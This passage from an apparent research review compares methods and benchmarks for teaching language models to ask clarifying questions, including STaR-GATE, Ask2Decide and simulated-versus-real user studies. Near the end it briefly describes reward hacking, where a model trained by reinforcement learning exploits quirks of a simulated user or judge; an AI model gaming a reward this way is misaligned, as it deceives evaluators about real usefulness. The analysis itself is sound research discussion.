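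No real user took part in the training or the evaluation. GPT-4 wrote the personas and the gold responses, and judged the final answers. It was prompted to create characters who could appear in a story with a complex plot. One of them, Zara, exchanges letters with a stranger who sent her a message in a bottle. Her gold response for the job interview recommends preparing for unexpected questions, "much like the enigmatic letters you've been receiving". A conversation that uncovers the letters makes this sentence easier to predict but doesn't improve the advice. The judging has a similar weakness. GPT-4 had to choose the answer "more aligned with the user's background and preferences", so an answer can do well by mentioning personal details that don't help.

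## Testing the questions on simulated and real people

STaR-GATE's 72% win rate comes from a test in which language models played the users and judged the answers. Before relying on such a system, a tester would want to know whether it asks only when a reply would change the result, and whether it uses the reply. The tester would also have to check that real people reply much as the simulated users did.

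### Letting questions compete with answers

STaR-GATE doesn't teach a model to skip needless questions. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, compared questions with direct answers. They suspected that ordinary feedback training discourages questions because raters see only the model's next reply. An answer that assumes one reading of the request looks more complete than a question, and the rater never sees what the question would have led to.

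The method simulates the rest of the conversation before scoring a reply. The model proposes several replies to a request, including questions and direct answers. Simulated users respond to each question according to what they meant by the request, and the model then gives each user an answer. A question's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they expected, and a direct answer's score is the share it satisfies immediately. If a question and a direct answer tie, the method chooses the direct answer.

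Suppose three people ask who won the football final, and each means a different sport. A direct answer can be right for only one of them, so it scores at most 1/3. If the model asks which sport they mean and then answers two of them correctly, asking scores 2/3, so it is the better choice. If all three mean the same sport, a correct direct answer scores 1. Asking can at best equal that score, and a tie favors the direct answer, so the model learns not to ask in such cases.

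Zhang and colleagues tested this on short factual questions that people had typed into Google, for which annotators had collected the acceptable answers. Of the 1,960 test questions, 1,172 were ambiguous, with an average of 3.7 answers each. They trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters and measured F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of expected answers that it finds. Their method improved F1 by 4–5% over training on preferences about the next reply alone. When models could choose whether to ask a question, they made that choice about 3% more accurately with this method than with existing ones.

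These gains are modest, but their source is clearer than in STaR-GATE, where much of the improvement seems to come from the answers. Zhang and colleagues paired every model that could ask questions with the same separate answering model, so a difference in score reflects the questions.

The simulated users are less convincing. In the evaluation, GPT-4 played each user by looking at the answer that user expected and working backwards to a reply. The researchers discarded replies that gave the answer away. Still, a real person who asks a factual question usually doesn't know the answer, and may not understand the distinction the model is asking about. The method also creates one user for each acceptable answer, so a rare reading counts as much as a common one, which favours asking. If nine people in ten mean the same thing by a request, it may be better to answer it and let the tenth person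 object.

*Socratic Students* (Ambati, Niu and colleagues, 2025) also judges questions by their results, but in mathematics and programming. A small "student" model may ask a much larger "teacher" model five questions, and the teacher is told not to reveal the final answer. At each turn, the researchers generate several candidate questions, send each one to the teacher, and measure how well the student can then solve the problem. They train the student towards the best question and, unlike STaR-GATE, away from the others.

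Training raised Pass@5, the probability that at least one of five attempts is correct, by up to 54.7 percentage points in mathematics and 22.9 in programming, compared with students that asked questions without this training. The largest gains must have come early in the conversation, because by the end of five turns even the untrained students' questions had raised Pass@5 in mathematics by 78 to 85 points, which left little room for improvement. Trained students reached the same level with three fewer questions, which may matter more in practice than the gain in Pass@5.

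The teacher, however, is an unusually good source of information. Ambati and colleagues kept only problems that the teacher could solve and the student mostly couldn't, so the student always had something useful to learn. Someone planning a trip or a work schedule, by contrast, may not know which of their circumstances the model needs to take into account.

### Working out which facts matter

In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built Ask2Decide, a benchmark that calculates whether a missing fact matters. It has 43 planning tasks in areas such as delivery routes, staff rosters and production. The model being tested, called the agent, receives a short request and the organisation's records. An operator, played by a person or another model, has notes about today that aren't in the records, such as a road closure or a nurse's lapsed certificate.

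The agent can question the operator and use a solver (optimisation software) before it submits a plan. It is told that its first plan will count. If the operator rejects the plan, the agent can revise it up to twice.

To value a fact, Tang and colleagues first define the loss of a plan. The loss is 1 if the plan is infeasible, meaning that it breaks a constraint. Otherwise it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. The value of knowing fact h is then its regret:

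Δ(h) = min over plans x of max{ loss of x if h is false, loss of x if h is true }

An agent that doesn't know whether h is true picks the plan whose worse outcome is least bad, and the regret is the loss in that outcome.

In an example with invented numbers, the shortest delivery route is 100 km, but if one driver has to be back by 10:00, the shortest feasible route is 120 km. The 100 km plan has a loss of 0 without the deadline and 1 with it. The 120 km plan has a loss of 0.2 without the deadline, because it is 20% longer than necessary, and 0 with it. The 120 km plan is the safer choice, and the regret is 0.2. If the same route were best either way, the regret would be zero and there would be no reason to ask.

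OPEN's expected information gain, by contrast, counts whatever an answer reveals about the user, whether or not it affects what the system should do. One Ask2Decide task involves blending ingredients for sweets using records that contain outdated prices. Correcting the price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best blend unchanged, so relying on the old price causes zero regret. Correcting the price of maltose does change the best blend, but a measure of information about prices would reward questions about both ingredients.

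The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. In a task with two minibuses, the first has to return by 10:00 instead of 11:40. The regret of this fact is 0.353 for an agent that has only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows all the other notes. For a 25-minute limit on each passenger's ride, the regret is zero by itself and rises to 0.141 once the agent knows the other facts. A fixed checklist of important questions would therefore not work well, even within a single task.

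Many of the facts that matter have a "twin", a similar fact about something else that doesn't change the best plan. For example, the twin of the first minibus's deadline is that the second minibus has to return by 10:40. An agent that asks about everything will learn both facts, but an agent that works out what could affect its plan should learn more of the facts that matter than their twins.

### How people replied

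Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. Tang and colleagues compared these people with an uncalibrated simulated user, a language model given only the notes and the rules for answering. They then used the human sessions to build a calibrated one.

| | People | Uncalibrated simulated user | Calibrated simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
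| Characters per reply | 24 | 35 | 25 |
| Notes disclosed per reply | 1.36 | 1.24 | 1.41 |
| Left out the correcting fact after a wrong plan | 43% | 7% | 48% |
| Final plan feasible | 92% | 94% | 92% |

People and the uncalibrated model differed most in how they responded to a wrong plan. People often said only that it was wrong, or gave a hint, while the model nearly always gave the agent the fact it needed to fix the plan. In ordinary replies, though, the model disclosed slightly fewer notes than people did.

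The 43% probably comes from a few dozen replies, since the first plan was infeasible in only 26 of the 79 sessions. The setting may also have affected the figure by encouraging short replies, because participants were relaying facts from notes about somebody else's business and the app stopped them from pasting text. Someone planning their own deliveries might explain more, or might be too busy to do so.

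The agent's first plans were infeasible in 48.5% of runs with the uncalibrated simulated user and 32.9% of sessions with people. For final plans, the rates were 6.1% and 7.6%, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. The simulated and real users therefore differed much more in their replies than in how often they ended up with an infeasible plan.

The calibrated simulated user first uses software to decide how to respond, for example by rejecting a plan without explanation, at rates taken from nine of the participants. One call to a language model then selects the relevant facts, and a second writes a reply of a typical human length. About 1% of the simulated user's answers were wrong or invented. When a scripted agent asked it about every note, the agent reached the best plan on 21 of the 22 tasks. The agent failed on the other task because the simulated user mentioned a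 football match but not that the person couldn't attend it.

### What the agents asked

Tang and colleagues then tested four models on all 43 tasks with the calibrated simulated user, so the results below don't come from conversations with people. Three of the four are "Flash" models, a label usually given to lighter, cheaper versions.

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 Flash |
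|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per task | 8.2 | 3.9 | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| First plan infeasible | 58% | 79% | 81% | 98% |
| Loss of first plan | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Loss when given every fact | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Decisive facts learned | 52% | 39% | 43% | 3% |
| Twins learned | 41% | 32% | 38% | 0% |

When the agents received every fact at the start, only 5–28% of their plans were infeasible. They could usually solve the problem once they knew what it was, but they often failed to find out.

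Apart from GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked very few questions, the models learned decisive facts only slightly more often than twins. The error margins overlap, so even this difference is uncertain. It disappeared on 17 larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task and learned 37% of the decisive facts and 39% of the twins.

The benchmark's operator answers only questions about a specific object, such as "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?", which makes asking harder than it often is in real life. If the agent asks whether there are any other constraints, it learns nothing. Tang and colleagues need this rule because the operator could otherwise reveal every note at once. But it excludes the broad, open-ended questions that worked best for articles in GATE's experiment with people. A real dispatcher who heard "Is anything different today?" might well mention the closed road.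 The high failure rates therefore reflect how well models choose specific questions, and probably overstate how often they would fail with a helpful colleague.

The agents could have used their solver to choose better questions. Before asking about a possible deadline, for example, an agent could run the solver with and without the deadline to see whether the best plan changes. Tang and colleagues suggest ranking questions by regret in this way, but they didn't test it.

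Feedback made up for much of the poor questioning. After up to two revisions, GLM-5.3 Flash's average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62, although it had asked less than one question per task. The other three models started with losses between 0.60 and 0.82 and finished between 0.42 and 0.45. A test that scored only the final plan would have found almost no difference among those three, which is a reason to examine the questions separately, as Andukuri and colleagues did.

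### What this means for training on simulated users

Ask2Decide did not test STaR-GATE or any other model trained specifically to ask questions. Its most striking result, the gap between 43% and 7%, also has no direct counterpart in STaR-GATE. STaR-GATE's conversations end when the Questioner gives its advice, so the Roleplayer never responds to a wrong answer.

More generally, STaR-GATE rewards whatever questions work on its Roleplayer, and nobody has compared the Roleplayer's replies with people's. Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, point out that simulated users tend to be cooperative because the models behind them are, whereas real users may be unclear, impatient or reluctant to share information.

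A less obliging simulated user can change the results a lot. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's performance as the assistant in coding and mathematics conversations fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when a model trained to write like users replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user. GPT-4o's messages as the user were simple and direct, which made the assistant's job easier.

Stronger training could make the problem worse. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many approaches and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. The blog post *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* warns that a model trained this way can exploit any unrealistic feature of a simulated user. If some odd wording makes the simulated user cooperate, the model will find it with enough training, even if the wording would not work on a person. STaR-GATE's fine-tuning is milder, but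 its lower win rates with unfamiliar Roleplayers are consistent with some of this effect. As a precaution, Zhang and colleagues trained with one simulated user and evaluated with a different one.

Calibration is another option, and Tang and colleagues' version needed only 79 short sessions. It corrected the largest difference in the replies but had little effect on the agent's results. On 24 tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's first plan was infeasible on 14 with the uncalibrated simulated user and 16 with the calibrated one. Giving the agent all the facts in advance reduced this to one or two. Either simulated user would therefore have led to the same main conclusion about that agent. Training requires a more accurate simulated user, because a model can adapt to flaws that make little difference in a single test.

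Real people seem willing to answer questions when they have a task of their own to finish. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) studied people using an AI agent for spreadsheet tasks such as a budget or a holiday plan. In a mode where the agent asked questions and proposed a plan, participants directly answered 88 of its 99 questions. The questions prompted 37% of the new requirements that people expressed, while people raised 46% unprompted. Sessions averaged 10.4 minutes in this mode and 8.8 minutes without it.

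People were ready to answer questions here, even though their rejections in Ask2Decide were unhelpful. These findings are compatible because a person who says only "that's wrong" may still answer a specific question about what is wrong. An agent whose plan is rejected without explanation therefore has good reason to ask such a question before it tries another plan.

### Goodman's work at humans&

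The quality of simulated users also matters for Goodman's current work at humans&, the startup he co-founded. Scale Venture Partners, one of its investors, writes in *Humans&* that the company trains models for long-term collaboration instead of single-turn tasks. The models are meant to help users clarify their intent, propose plans, negotiate trade-offs and keep track of context over time. The team also includes Eric Zelikman, who led the work on STaR. The company's aims and people overlap with those of the earlier papers, but that doesn't establish that it uses STaR-GATE's method.

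humans& trained Ampersand v0.1, its model of October 2026, in long simulations with Persimmon, the company's own model of users. Tang and colleagues' comparison suggests how to check a model like Persimmon: give it the same conversations as real people, compare the replies, and see whether an assistant reaches the same results with both. Long simulations make the second part especially important, because one unrealistically helpful reply can make every later turn easier.
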